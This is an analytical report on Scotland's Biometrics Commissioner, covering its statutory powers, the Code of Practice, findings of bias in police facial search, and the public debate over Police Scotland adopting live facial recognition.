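# The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, the Code of Practice and the debate over live facial recognition

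## Why Scotland created the office and what the 2020 Act provides

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner is an independent public official who oversees what policing bodies in Scotland do with fingerprints, DNA, photographs and other data that can identify a person. The office covers Police Scotland, the national force; the Scottish Police Authority (SPA), which oversees the force and runs its forensic services; and the Police Investigations and Review Commissioner (PIRC), which investigates serious incidents involving the police. Dr Brian Plastow, the first Commissioner, took up the post in April 2021.

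One reason for having such an official is that police take fingerprints, photographs and DNA, without asking for consent, from people they have arrested. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* points out that these people are often at their most vulnerable at the time. Scotland had about 102,000 custody episodes that year.

### The terms

Section 34 of the *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020* defines biometric data as information about an individual's physical, biological, physiological or behavioural characteristics that can help establish who the individual is, alone or in combination with other information. It covers prints taken from the body, photographs and other recordings, samples, and information derived from those samples. The definition is broad enough to include an ordinary custody photograph, even if no software ever analyses it.

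A biometric template is the numerical code that software computes from a face image to compare that face with others. The Act does not define templates separately, but a code that can identify a person from their face clearly falls within section 34's definition of biometric data.

Police can compare facial images in two ways. In a retrospective facial search, an officer compares an image from a past event, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with stored police images. In live facial recognition (LFR), software compares the faces of people passing a camera in real time with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for.

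The Act names neither technique, but it requires the Commissioner to consider technology "used or capable of being used" for handling biometric data. While the Bill was going through the Scottish Parliament, the Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Notes* listed facial recognition among "second-generation biometrics", along with remote iris recognition and voice pattern analysis. If the definition falls behind the technology, section 35 allows ministers to change it by regulations, with Parliament's approval.

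### From advisory group to Act

The Fraser report of 2008 had covered DNA and fingerprints, and the police inspectorate's 2016 review had covered facial search. In 2017 the Scottish Government asked an Independent Advisory Group, led by the solicitor advocate John Scott QC, to look at how police take, use and keep biometric data as a whole. The group's 2018 report recommended an independent commissioner and a code of practice, according to *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner* (2026), the Scottish Government's consultation paper for the later review of the office. The 2018 report, which the Scottish Government published, also lists what such a commissioner should have: an independent complaints mechanism, power to start investigations unprompted, codes of practice to which bodies would have to answer, and a duty to report to Parliament every year.

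The group wanted a remit that went beyond the police, but the government's Bill was narrower. When Humza Yousaf, then justice secretary, introduced it on 30 May 2019, it covered only Police Scotland and the SPA, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Bill Stage 1 Report* (2019). The Parliament's Justice Committee thought a commissioner timely and necessary but found the Bill too weak. The Law Society of Scotland's *MSPs call for extra powers for biometrics commissioner* reported that the committee's members wanted the office to cover other forces working in Scotland, such as the British Transport Police and the National Crime Agency, and wanted stronger means of enforcing the code.

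They got most of the stronger powers they had asked for but little of the wider remit. Amendments at Stage 2, when a committee considers changes to a Bill, made compliance with the code of practice a duty. The Scottish Parliament's *Supplementary Financial Memorandum* costed the other main additions: the inclusion of the PIRC in the Commissioner's remit, a complaints procedure, periodic reviews of the Commissioner's functions, and compliance notices to enforce the code. Yousaf moved the amendment that added the PIRC. James Kelly, a Labour member of the committee, proposed a much wider remit. His amendment in the Scottish Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments for Stage 2* (2020) would have added local authorities and health boards, among others, but none of them appears in the Act.

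Parliament passed the Bill on 10 March 2020. Biometric Update's *Scottish Parliament passes bill to address police use of biometric data* reports that the vote was unanimous. Amendments had given the Commissioner much more power over the listed bodies, whose number had grown by one. Most of the provisions came into force on 1 December that year.

### What the Commissioner can and cannot compel

The Commissioner's general function under section 2 is to "support and promote" lawful, effective and ethical practice. Much of the work is advisory. The Commissioner keeps law, policy and practice under review, explains to the public what powers the police have and how to challenge them, commissions research and makes recommendations. In this work, the Commissioner must have regard to the interests of under-18s and vulnerable people. The Act does not require the police to get the Commissioner's permission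 before they buy or switch on a new system, and it gives the Commissioner no veto.

The subject matter is wide, though. According to the *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 Explanatory Notes*, "police purposes" covers anything the police legitimately do, including identifying a dead body when nobody suspects a crime. The main exclusion is national security. If a chief constable decides that the force must keep someone's data on that ground, a separate UK commissioner reviews the decision.

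The Commissioner also writes the code of practice (the Code), after consulting twelve named officeholders and organisations. The Code needs ministers' approval. They can change it only with the Commissioner's consent, and must give reasons if they refuse to approve it. Regulations approved by a vote in Parliament then bring it into effect. The first Code took effect on 16 November 2022.

The Commissioner can issue an information notice to find out whether a body is following the Code, or to carry out any other function. The notice is a written demand that sets out what the body must supply, in what form, by when and why. It can cover information that people know but never recorded, and it can require someone to give a statement in person. A recipient may withhold whatever a Scottish court would allow a witness to withhold, and prosecutors cannot use a statement given under a notice against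 the person who made it. If the recipient refuses without reasonable excuse, or conceals or destroys material, the Commissioner may report the matter to the Court of Session, Scotland's senior civil court. The power covers only the three listed bodies, so a company that supplies the police with matching software has no duty to answer.

When the Commissioner finds that a body has broken the Code, the Commissioner must publish a report and lay it before Parliament, unless the failure is too minor to merit one. The Commissioner may also report on any other matter within the role. Recommendations in these reports are not binding, but the Commissioner can require a body to respond to them, and must require a response if a recommendation concerns technology. The body must then state in writing what it has done or will do, or why it will not act, and the Commissioner normally publishes the response.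 A police force can therefore reject a recommendation about facial recognition, provided it gives its reasons. If it fails to reply, the Commissioner can publicise the failure, but the Act provides no way to take that failure to court.

A compliance notice is stronger. It identifies the provision of the Code that was breached and the act or omission that breached it, then orders specific steps by a deadline, either to remedy the breach or to ensure future compliance. The Commissioner can extend the deadline or revoke the notice, but can change the steps only with the recipient's agreement. The Commissioner can issue a notice only for a failure to follow the Code, not for a practice that the Commissioner thinks unwise but the Code does not cover.

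If a body refuses or fails to comply with a compliance notice or an information notice without reasonable excuse, the Commissioner may report it to the Court of Session. After hearing the evidence, the court may make an enforcement order, treat the matter as contempt of court, or do both. The Commissioner cannot impose a fine. The offence in the information-gathering part of the Act applies to the Commissioner's own past and present staff, who face a fine if they knowingly disclose confidential material without authority.

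Section 9 is the important provision for members of the public. Police officers and staff, the SPA and the PIRC "must comply" with the Code, and any court or tribunal must take it into account where it is relevant. But a breach does not of itself give anyone grounds for legal action. Someone whose photograph the police have kept for too long would need another ground, such as human rights or data protection law, and could then rely on the breach in support.

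Individuals can also complain to the Commissioner, whether or not they have complained to the police first. The complaint must be about their own data, although someone else may bring it on their behalf. A campaign group that objects to a practice in general would therefore have to find a person affected by it.

### A small office that answers to Parliament

The Monarch appoints the Commissioner on the Scottish Parliament's nomination, for a single term of up to eight years. Removing a Commissioner requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Parliament. Anyone who has worked for one of the overseen bodies within the past year is ineligible. The Parliament's corporate body funds the office and can give directions on a few practical matters, such as premises and the form of the annual report. Beyond those matters, the Commissioner is not subject to the general control of Parliament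 or Government, according to the *Explanatory Notes*.

Plastow's appointment began on 12 April 2021 and runs for the full eight years. He has three permanent staff and, by his own account, a single self-contained office in an Edinburgh building shared with other parliamentary watchdogs. The public services ombudsman's team handles the payroll. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Business Plan 2026/27* gives the core budget as £562,000, of which £456,000 goes on staff.

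Because the office has so few staff, it has borrowed expertise from the organisations it oversees. A Police Scotland chief inspector served as its Director for ten months of 2024/25. Since September 2025 it has had a senior fingerprint examiner on a two-year secondment from the SPA's forensic services. Plastow defends the arrangement as good value and a source of technical skill the team would otherwise lack. That seems fair, but the arrangement leaves the office relying on the police and their forensic service for some of the knowledge it needs to check them.

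### Who falls outside

Some of the bodies that collect and share biometric data in the justice system are outside the Commissioner's oversight, and prisons are the clearest example. Staff at every Scottish jail take fingerprints and photographs from prisoners, who number more than 8,000, and the prison service shares this data with the police. The Code governs what Police Scotland does with a prisoner's fingerprints once it has them, but not how the prison took them or when it destroys its own copy. In remarks reported in Holyrood's *Chief inspector of prisons would welcome oversight over use of biometric technology*, Plastow said that the UK's data protection regulator and its covert surveillance regulator each cover a part, but nobody has general oversight of the open use of biometrics in Scottish prisons. Wendy Sinclair-Gieben, then chief inspector of prisons, favoured giving him that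 role.

The Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, which prosecutes crime in Scotland, is also outside the remit, although its cases involve biometric data about accused people and witnesses. The remit also excludes the UK-wide forces that operate in Scotland, including the National Crime Agency, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the British Transport Police and the Ministry of Defence Police. It does not cover cameras run by councils and private businesses in public places, and Scotland has no surveillance camera commissioner to oversee them. None of these organisations would have to follow the Code if they used LFR in Scotland.

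Ministers can close some of these gaps without a new Act. Sections 2(7) and 9(4) let them add a body to the Commissioner's list, and to the list of those bound by the Code, through regulations that the Scottish Parliament must approve. The Commissioner's oversight and the Code would cover only that body's handling of biometric data for criminal justice and police purposes, so a health board added this way would not have to account for how it identifies patients. Adding UK-wide forces would ultimately need approval from the UK Parliament, through an order under the Scotland Act 1998 or a UK Act, as the Scottish Government acknowledged in a footnote to its consultation paper.

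Plastow has pressed for years to expand his remit. In a letter to the convener of the Parliament's Criminal Justice Committee in June 2026, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2026) argued that biometric data "is not the sole preserve of the three policing bodies" he oversees, giving prisons as his first example. He also proposed low-cost oversight of public safety cameras, under a separate code of practice, because of where AI-enabled surveillance was heading. He said the Chief Constable and the SPA's chair had given similar advice.

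### The 2026 review

He was writing during a review that the Act required. Under section 6, ministers had to report on the Commissioner's functions within a year of the end of his first strategic plan, and say whether they should use their powers to change the two lists. The plan expired on 30 November 2025, so the report was due by 30 November 2026.

Officials held private meetings between September 2025 and January 2026, and the government then held a public consultation from 27 February to 26 May. The Scottish Government reported 14 responses, nine of them from organisations, including the British Transport Police, the SPA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the penal reform charity Howard League Scotland. Police Scotland, which has the most at stake, met officials in November but is not on the government's list of respondents.

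According to the Scottish Government's summary of responses, eight of the twelve respondents who answered the question thought the Commissioner's functions were appropriate and four did not. Four thought the list of bodies was appropriate and seven did not. These numbers are too small to measure Scottish opinion, and the respondents' arguments are more useful than the tally.

Those content with the list said that the three bodies are the main users of biometric data in policing, that Parliament had meant the scope to be focused, and that a short list keeps oversight manageable. The last point has some force because the office has only three permanent staff. Critics said that the data passes between organisations and oversight should follow it. They named the UK-wide forces, the prison service and prosecutors, and some also named immigration enforcement, the NHS and private forensic laboratories.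 They accepted that any expansion would need a corresponding increase in funding.

Other respondents focused on the Commissioner's powers. One view was that an official whose function is to "support and promote" good practice risks looking like a backer of police projects, which would damage his independence. Respondents also called for stronger inspection powers, a more directive Code and prior authorisation for certain technologies, including LFR. Prior authorisation would be a significant change, since the Commissioner currently authorises nothing. Another objection was that the office might not justify its cost while public budgets are tight.

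Ministers published their report on 27 November 2026, three days before the deadline. They will carry out a "scoping exercise" on regulations to bring prison biometrics within the Commissioner's remit (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner*). They will also seek the UK Government's consent to extend oversight to UK-wide bodies such as the National Crime Agency and the British Transport Police. They promised only further thought on other criminal justice bodies and public space camera partnerships. Plastow welcomed the announcement, saying that reliable identification helps prevent escapes and mistaken releases but that such sensitive data needs special protection.

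None of this has yet changed the remit. The prison proposal is the easiest to adopt because the Scottish Parliament can approve it alone, but a scoping exercise is still some way from draft regulations, and O'Sullivan gives no date for either. The proposal for UK-wide forces depends on decisions in London. Plastow's term ends by April 2029, and the next review of the office is not due until 2031.

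## What the Code requires and what the Commissioner's checks have found

In his first statutory review of the Code, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) says he laid a draft before the Scottish Parliament in April 2022. The Parliament's Criminal Justice Committee cleared the text in June, and Keith Brown, then justice secretary, approved it unchanged in August. Ministers laid the regulations in September, and the Code took effect that November.

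### The twelve principles

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Code of Practice* (2022) requires adherence to twelve principles: lawful authority and legal basis; necessity; proportionality; enhancing public safety and the public good; ethical behaviour; respect for human rights; justice and accountability; encouraging scientific and technological advancement; protecting children, young people and vulnerable adults; promoting privacy-enhancing technology; promoting equality; and keeping data only for periods the law authorises.

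Handling biometric data is strictly necessary only if it meets a pressing social need that the police cannot reasonably meet by less intrusive means. It is proportionate if the police do no more than the purpose requires and the benefit outweighs the harm to the person's rights. If a shop's camera records a theft and the staff know the thief by name, the police have no need to run his face through a database. If nobody knows him, searching custody photographs may be necessary, but collecting and keeping the face of every customer who came in that day would be disproportionate to the crime.

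Some of the other principles set specific rules. Scots law sets no time limit for keeping custody photographs, so the Code applies to them the limit for DNA and fingerprints from the same case. When the police delete a record, they should also delete any copies on other databases. If they report a biometric data breach to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, they must tell Plastow too. Police who take data without consent should have a way of telling people why they are taking it, how long they may keep it and how to complain. Any matching algorithm they use should be "free from bias".

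Most of these rules use "should" rather than "must". Compliance is a legal duty, but the softer wording gives the Commissioner considerable discretion over what counts as a breach.

The Scottish Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, has a more basic reservation. Its *SHRC response to the first statutory review* (2025) points out that respect for human rights is one of the Code's twelve principles, and suggests that human rights could better underpin the Code as a whole.

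### Adopting new technology

Part 6 of the Code deals with technology that the police do not yet use. Availability is not a sufficient reason to adopt a technology. Even one that is lawful, necessary and proportionate may be unwise to adopt if it unavoidably intrudes on bystanders or damages public confidence.

A flowchart in an appendix sets out the steps. Whoever proposes the technology writes a business case giving its legal basis and expected benefits. The organisation then completes three impact assessments: one on data protection, one on equality and human rights, and one on the effect on the community. It also puts the proposal through internal approval. If the proposal passes, the organisation may send it for an independent ethical assessment by the Commissioner and his advisory group, which includes academics, police officers, prosecutors and regulators. The Commissioner and the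 group can recommend for or against approval, or ask for more work.

Police Scotland can decide not to ask for this assessment, and if it does ask, it still makes the final decision.

In the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Schedule of proposed amendments to Code of Practice*, Plastow proposes deleting the flowchart but gives no reason. His changes to the text of Part 6 are "contextual only". Elsewhere he proposes firmer rules, including an express ban on keeping biometric data indefinitely without periodic review and a requirement for separate policies on children's data.

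Consultation on the revised Code closed on 4 September 2026. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Code of Practice* web page, the office planned to publish the updated text in the autumn and then submit it to ministers. In 2025, Plastow estimated that a revised Code was more likely to take effect in 2027 than in late 2026. The 2022 Code applies until the revised one takes effect.

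### How the Commissioner checks compliance

The first formal assessment took place over the winter of 2023/24. Each of the three bodies answered 64 questions about its own practice. The Commissioner's office reviewed the answers and the supporting evidence, Plastow discussed them with senior people from each body, and the bodies checked a draft report for factual errors. Plastow then published an executive summary for each body.

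The second round, a year later, was much lighter. Plastow asked the bodies to revisit their earlier answers, consider what had changed and send him a letter of assurance. In both years he concluded that all three complied with the Code.

Plastow calls the method "validated self-assessment" and defends it as a way to avoid burdening public services with paperwork. That is understandable for such a small office. But nobody outside can check the result, because the office does not publish the completed questionnaires. Plastow says they may contain sensitive operational information and that the Act forbids his staff to disclose confidential material. Redacted versions would at least let readers see what the police had said about themselves.

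By late September 2025 Plastow had found no breaches and issued no compliance notices. His *Outcomes Report 2021-25* (2026), which he laid before Parliament in June 2026, still counted six complaints, none of them upheld. The Commissioner's *Code of Practice* consultation page, from summer 2026, again records no breaches, but the latest formal assessment it cites is for 2024/25. Plastow published his next annual report on 30 September. *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation* (O'Sullivan, 2026) mentions that report's review of fingerprints and its new four-year plan, but no breaches or new complaint figures.

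### What six complaints can show

All six complaints came from people whom Police Scotland had arrested or otherwise dealt with in criminal investigations. Two were about being arrested, so the office redirected them to the police. Of the four that concerned biometric data, two came from convicted people whose data the police held lawfully. The third came from someone found not guilty in court, whose data the police had already scheduled for destruction. In the fourth case, the police had already deleted the data. Over roughly the same three years, Police Scotland recorded 303,761 custody episodes.

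Plastow calls this "an extraordinarily good news story". He takes it as a sign of public confidence and infers that people largely understand why the police took their data.

Little can be inferred from the low number of complaints. Police Scotland began giving arrested people a leaflet about their data, the Code and the complaints procedure only in the summer of 2024, more than eighteen months after the Code took effect. Before then, they would have had little reason to know that the Commissioner existed. Nobody complained in 2023, two people did in 2024, and four did in the first nine months of 2025. Growing awareness could explain the increase, but the numbers are far too small to prove it.

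It is also unclear how many people have received the leaflet. In the *Outcomes Report*, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner infers the number from the 41,243 custody episodes in 2024/25 that met the criteria for taking biometrics. This estimate is probably too high, because the year began in April, before the leaflet was in use. The comparison with 300,000 custody episodes is also less impressive given that only about 40% of episodes in 2024/25 met the criteria.

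When Plastow opened the draft Code to public comment for two months in 2022, nobody replied, which he explained by pointing out that his new website had few visitors. The lack of complaints could have a similar explanation. People can also complain only about something they have noticed, and someone whose photograph stayed on a second database after the police deleted the original would probably never find out. Surveys for the Commissioner in 2021 and 2025 are better evidence of general confidence, but they covered the wider public, not people the police had arrested.

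The Code has called for police to give people this information since November 2022, and Plastow recommended in February and March 2023 that Police Scotland do so. He still found the force compliant the following winter, before the leaflet existed. Officers may have been passing on some of the information in other ways. If they were not, he treated a missing safeguard as something to improve rather than as a breach of the Code.

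### Evidence in an American cloud

The only information notice so far concerned the Digital Evidence Sharing Capability, a Scottish Government system that lets criminal justice agencies share evidence electronically. During a pilot in Dundee, Police Scotland uploaded biometric data to the system, which ran on a large US cloud provider's infrastructure. The Code requires the police to comply with data protection law, and in April 2023 Plastow used the notice to check whether they were doing so.

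Police Scotland's answer did not settle the Commissioner's concerns, and he wrote again in October 2023 about the "offshoring" of sensitive Scottish data. He was worried about data security and data sovereignty, which means whose laws govern the data and who can access it. He warned of a potential conflict with the Code but never ruled that there had been a breach.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then relaxed the test for sending personal data abroad. The receiving country previously had to protect the data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the UK's. Its protection now only has to be "not materially lower", so foreign law no longer has to match the UK's rules in form or substance. In October 2025, with guidance from the Information Commissioner still to come, Plastow concluded that Police Scotland "currently remain in compliance". He reported no change in where the police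 kept the data, so it seems the dispute eased because Westminster had lowered the legal standard. His questions about sovereignty and security are as relevant as they were in 2023.

### Children, DNA, fingerprints and retention

Plastow also publishes assurance reviews, each covering one type of biometric data or one group of people. The first five, published between February 2023 and March 2025, produced 18 recommendations. He says the police and the SPA accepted all of them.

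The first two checks covered vulnerable adults and children. Plastow and his partners recommended that people in custody get better information and that the police decide case by case whether to take a child's data. In March 2024 Police Scotland changed its policy to take biometrics from under-18s only in connection with violent or sexual offences, or by exception. Scottish Legal News' *Biometrics chief welcomes drop in child data capture* reports that the number of children who had at least one biometric taken fell from 2,003 in 2023/24 to 1,851 in 2024/25.

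That is a fall of about 7.5%, which is modest for a policy that makes taking a child's data the exception for most offences. Police in Scotland arrest around 4,000 children a year, according to Plastow's remarks in Holyrood's *Police Scotland reduces the number of cases*, so the number of children whose biometrics they take is still almost half the number they arrest. One year's change also cannot show how much of the fall came from the policy rather than from changes in the number of arrests or the kinds of offence.

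The DNA review of February 2025 found no compliance problems but made seven recommendations. One was to produce more DNA profiles to the newer DNA24 standard, which would reduce chance matches and clear innocent suspects faster. Another was to develop a joint police and SPA biometrics strategy. Plastow said that without one there was "no clear vision" of what the police wanted from the technology. Biometric Update's *Scotland's police needs strategy for biometric data* reports that he wanted the strategy approved by 31 October 2025. In June 2026 the strategy was still "nearly finalised".

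In 2011, a Scottish public inquiry into how experts had misidentified fingerprints in a 1999 case, HM Advocate v McKie, made 86 recommendations. After a fingerprint review published in March 2026, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2026) told Parliament that all the relevant ones had been carried out. By then, fuller figures that Police Scotland had begun publishing at Plastow's urging had shown that officers were often not taking fingerprints at all.

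In October 2024, Plastow and the Scottish Government published a joint review of how long the police keep data from convicted people. Scots law lets the police keep fingerprints and DNA indefinitely after a single conviction, however minor the offence. In *Gaughran v United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against keeping a convicted man's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely, without regard to the seriousness of his offence and with no real possibility of review.

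The joint review concluded, on the available evidence, that the Scottish legislation complies with human rights, but it recommended that Police Scotland draw up new policy options that expressly prohibit indefinite retention without periodic review. The Commissioner made an exception for data from unsolved crime scenes, which the police should keep until the crime is solved. A year later the force was still working on the new policy. The 2022 Code had already said that retention policy should reflect the *Gaughran* ruling, but Plastow again chose to make a recommendation rather than find a breach.

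### Retrospective facial search

The March 2025 review, which Plastow carried out with the police inspectorate, covered retrospective facial search in two UK databases, the Child Abuse Image Database and the Police National Database (PND), an intelligence database that holds custody images. The software measures how similar the submitted face is to each stored one and returns a shortlist for a person to examine. It does not compare features unique to one individual, as a fingerprint or DNA comparison does, and the Code describes face recognition as "a less reliable biometric".

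The reviewers found that 98% of the searches produced no potential intelligence lead. Much of the problem was the poor quality of Police Scotland's custody photographs. Some could not be uploaded to the PND, so a search could miss a person whom Scottish officers had already arrested and photographed. Some failures are unavoidable because software cannot find a face that is not in the database. The other 2% of searches produced only potential leads, which officers still had to investigate.

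A search can be lawful despite a low success rate, because one good lead in a murder or child abuse case could justify many fruitless searches. But proportionality depends partly on the benefit, and Police Scotland did not have good enough figures to show how large it was. The reviewers found no problem with compliance, but they asked the force to improve its policy, training and data, and to note the tools' limited effectiveness. By June 2026 the force had completed the work on training and data. Plastow had made no recommendations in his earlier review of police photographs, in March 2024, which looks odd given how much the poor custody images turned out to matter.

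A more serious problem emerged in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, had tested the PND's matching software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, for the Home Office. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's summary of the results, the software was more likely to misidentify women and people with black or brown skin. The bias was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance. A misidentification at this stage puts the wrong person on a shortlist. The officer who checks the list should rule that person out, but officers also make mistakes, so people in these groups face a greater risk of wrongly attracting police attention.

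Police Scotland responded by pausing its use of PND facial search.

Neither the two compliance assessments nor the facial search review had led to that pause. A questionnaire probably could not have uncovered the bias, because an organisation can describe its policies and training accurately without knowing its software's error rates, which only a controlled test on known faces will reveal. It is arguable whether the force was in breach of the Code before the pause. Under the Code, matching algorithms should be free from bias, and this one was not. In its defence, the force was using a shared UK system and stopped once the evidence appeared. Plastow has continued to report no breaches. He describes police use of biometrics from 2021 to 2025 as "lawful, ethical and effective", although "effective" is a generous description of facial search.

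To prevent a repeat, Plastow's draft revision of the Code would stop the three bodies from using retrospective facial search or LFR unless the NPL had independently tested the software and found no statistically significant demographic bias. This is much firmer than the current wording, which does not say who should test an algorithm or how. The results could still be misleading, because a small test can miss a serious difference between groups and a very large one can flag a trivial difference as statistically significant. Software may also pass at one threshold, the similarity score above which it reports a possible match, and fail at another. Plastow's schedule of amendments specifies neither a threshold nor a test size.

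The planned replacement for the PND tool is the Strategic Facial Matcher. In June 2026 Plastow reported that Police Scotland had agreed to be an early adopter, but did not report that it had started using the system. The force has also bought high-resolution cameras for all its custody centres (it had 72 in 2024/25). Better photographs should produce more usable leads, but correcting bias in the algorithm depends on the new software. Plastow expects the new images to be suitable for live facial recognition as well as retrospective searches.

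## Police Scotland's plans for live facial recognition and the public consultation

Police Scotland does not currently use live facial recognition, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *Police Scotland and SPA Forensic Services Joint Biometric Strategy* (2026). The Scottish debate therefore relies heavily on the experience of forces in England and Wales, especially the Metropolitan Police in London.

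### How a deployment works

Officers first compile a watchlist from images that the police lawfully hold, and the software computes a template from each one. A blurred or outdated photograph produces a poor template, which is a particular worry in Scotland given the state of its older custody images. If the watchlist still includes someone the police no longer want, officers may stop that person for no reason even when the software identifies them correctly. The Scottish Police Authority's *Discussion Paper on the Potential Adoption of Live Facial Recognition*, from April 2025, suggests periodic checks against national databases to keep the data accurate.

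Forces in England and Wales usually mount the cameras on vans, with signs on the vans and around the area. As people walk past, the software finds each face in the footage and computes a template. Bad lighting, an awkward angle or a scarf over the mouth can spoil the result. The Scottish Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, sees "little point" in spending millions of pounds on LFR unless officers also get new powers to remove face coverings from suspects, as Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reports.

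The software then scores how similar each passing face is to each face on the watchlist and issues an alert if a score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people the police are looking for but also flags more strangers who resemble them. A longer watchlist also produces more chances of a false match, because each passing face is compared with more people.

If a face matches nobody, the system pixelates it on the operator's screen and deletes the image in a fraction of a second, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025). If the system issues an alert, an officer compares the images and decides whether to approach the person. This check should catch many false matches, but an officer can misjudge a likeness or trust the software too readily.

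Quick deletion limits what the police can later do with the data. But the system has still taken a biometric measurement of everyone who walked past, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police. The argument over proportionality therefore concerns the whole crowd as well as the people officers stop.

### The parliamentary verdict of 2020

The Scottish Parliament's Justice Sub-Committee on Policing examined the technology in *Facial recognition: how policing in Scotland makes use of this technology*, published in February 2020. It concluded that Police Scotland could not justify investing in a technology with known racial and gender bias and unacceptable inaccuracy. It also thought LFR would be a radical departure from policing by consent, the principle that police authority rests on public approval. Police Scotland, which had included LFR in its long-term strategy, put the idea aside.

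Better software could resolve the sub-committee's objection about accuracy and bias, but the objection about consent would remain because it depends on what the public will accept.

### The national conversation

Martyn Evans, then chair of the SPA, reopened the question of LFR in June 2024, when he launched a "national conversation" on it at the first Scottish Biometrics Conference. Police Scotland, the SPA and the Commissioner set up a joint working group to run it. Police Scotland was to listen and then decide, the SPA to support and challenge the force, and the Commissioner to advise on compliance with the Code and the law.

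The group's discussion paper proposed three uses:

- **Night-time town centres:** police would deploy LFR at particular times in busy areas where analysis showed a heightened threat of men targeting women, or of sexual or violent incidents.
- **High-risk missing people:** police would look for young children, people with dementia and other vulnerable people at transport hubs, or wherever intelligence suggested they might be.
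- **Large indoor events:** police would look for terrorism suspects, registered sex offenders and people whose bail conditions or court orders barred them from attending.

These uses raise different problems. A watchlist of missing people would contain many who are not suspected of any crime, and the police would often have to use a family photo instead of a custody photograph. But finding a lost child quickly could save a life, which is about as strong a justification as the police could offer. The paper describes expected benefits in general terms, such as deterrence and saving officers' time, but its case for each use contains no estimate of how many people the police would find.

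In April 2025 the partners held five focus groups with 26 organisations, including equality bodies, victim support services and academics. None offered unqualified support. Participants wanted to know who would authorise each deployment and who would go on a watchlist, and they warned that lists of permitted uses tend to grow. Most of the organisations that also sent written submissions opposed LFR. About 70 delegates then attended a conference on 16 May, where they disagreed about whether the conversation should continue.

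### What the survey can tell us

The public survey was open to anyone who wanted to take part. It ran from 10 April to 4 May 2025 and drew 2,694 responses. The SPA and Police Scotland hosted it on their websites and publicised it on social media, and interest groups shared it with their networks.

Respondents were almost evenly split on LFR in Scottish policing generally, with 49% saying they were very or somewhat comfortable and 48% somewhat or very uncomfortable. Comfort was higher for each specific use: 60% for town centres at night, 59% for missing people and 60% for indoor events. Most respondents (64%) agreed that Police Scotland should carry out further public engagement.

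The increase of about ten points may show that people prefer a limited purpose to a general power, but the wording of the questions probably contributed to it. The town-centre question described places "where perpetrators target females", while the general question mentioned no threat. When asked directly whether restricting LFR to specific circumstances would change their view, 48% of respondents said it would make no difference and 30% said it would make them more comfortable.

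Police Scotland warned that the survey was not representative. According to FutureScot's *Survey results show public split over use of live facial recognition technology*, the force said a formal consultation using recognised polling methods would have to come before any operational decision. The sample was also too small to break down answers by ethnicity or disability, so the survey could not show what some of the people most worried about bias thought.

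Both sides have since overlooked the warning and made claims about the Scottish public that the survey does not support. A deputy chief constable called the results for the three uses "really positive for us", according to FutureScot's *Police Scotland to press ahead with live facial recognition technology*. A campaigner quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners slam Scottish police watchdog’s demands for more facial recognition* (2026) said that "almost half of Scots" would feel uncomfortable with LFR, apparently citing the survey's 48%.

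Representative polls are a better guide and are more favourable to the police. In 2021 polling for the Commissioner, which the Scottish Police Authority cites, 66% supported the force using face-identifying technology in public places to find wanted people. Support rose to 72% in 2025, then fell to 65% in 2026, when 22% were opposed.

These majorities are large, but the question mentions only the benefit of catching wanted people. It leaves out the scanning of everyone else, the risk of a false match and the content of the watchlist. The Scottish Police Authority acknowledged that the 2021 question was not specifically about LFR. The polls show that most Scots like the idea of the police using facial recognition to catch wanted people, but not how many would still like it after hearing how a deployment works.

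### The London evidence

Two London figures come up in the Scottish debate: 962 arrests in a year, and about 1.9 million faces scanned for every 1,000 arrests, or roughly 1,900 per arrest.

That ratio shows roughly how many faces police scan for each arrest. It is not an error rate, because almost all of those 1,900 faces would have triggered no alert. The figure may also include repeats, since someone who walks past the van twice may be counted twice. The ratio also depends on where police park the van, which could scan far more faces per arrest on a busy shopping street than on a quiet one without the software performing any worse.

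Neither figure separates arrests for murder from arrests for missing a court date, or shows how many arrests led to convictions or how many of those arrested would soon have been found anyway. To judge the benefit, Police Scotland would need to compare LFR with the same officers spending the same hours on other work.

StopWatch, a group that monitors police stops, reviewed 79 London deployments of live facial recognition (LFR) and 500 hours of footage between January and June 2024. According to the Scottish Police Authority's summary of the review, police stopped someone every 55 minutes on average and arrested someone every 128 minutes. That is about 545 stops and 234 arrests in total, or about three arrests per deployment. StopWatch concluded that evidence of LFR's effectiveness was limited.

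Three arrests per deployment could still be worthwhile if they involved dangerous people who had evaded the police for months. The figures also imply that more than half of the stops did not end in arrest. Some may have been mistakes, but others may have been checks on people complying with a court order.

### Accuracy and bias

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, reported in 2018 that LFR was inaccurate 98% of the time in London and 91% of the time in South Wales. Supporters in the police cite much better figures from the NPL, which published tests in 2023 of the software both police forces used. With the threshold at 0.6 and 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers it was supposed to find. It wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 other passers-by.

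Much of the gap comes from measuring different things. Big Brother Watch counted wrong matches as a share of all matches, while the NPL counted them as a share of everyone who walked past. Suppose 60,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. At the NPL's rates, the software would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten other people. More than half of the alerts would be wrong, even though the system falsely matched only one passer-by in 6,000. The 2018 percentages are also old, and the Biometrics Institute, an international membership body, thought the report had too little data to assess accuracy.

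At the 0.6 threshold, the NPL found no statistically significant difference in performance by ethnicity or sex. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged black people more often. The choice of threshold is therefore a civil rights decision as well as a technical one, because a force that lowered it to catch more suspects could introduce bias that the test did not find at 0.6.

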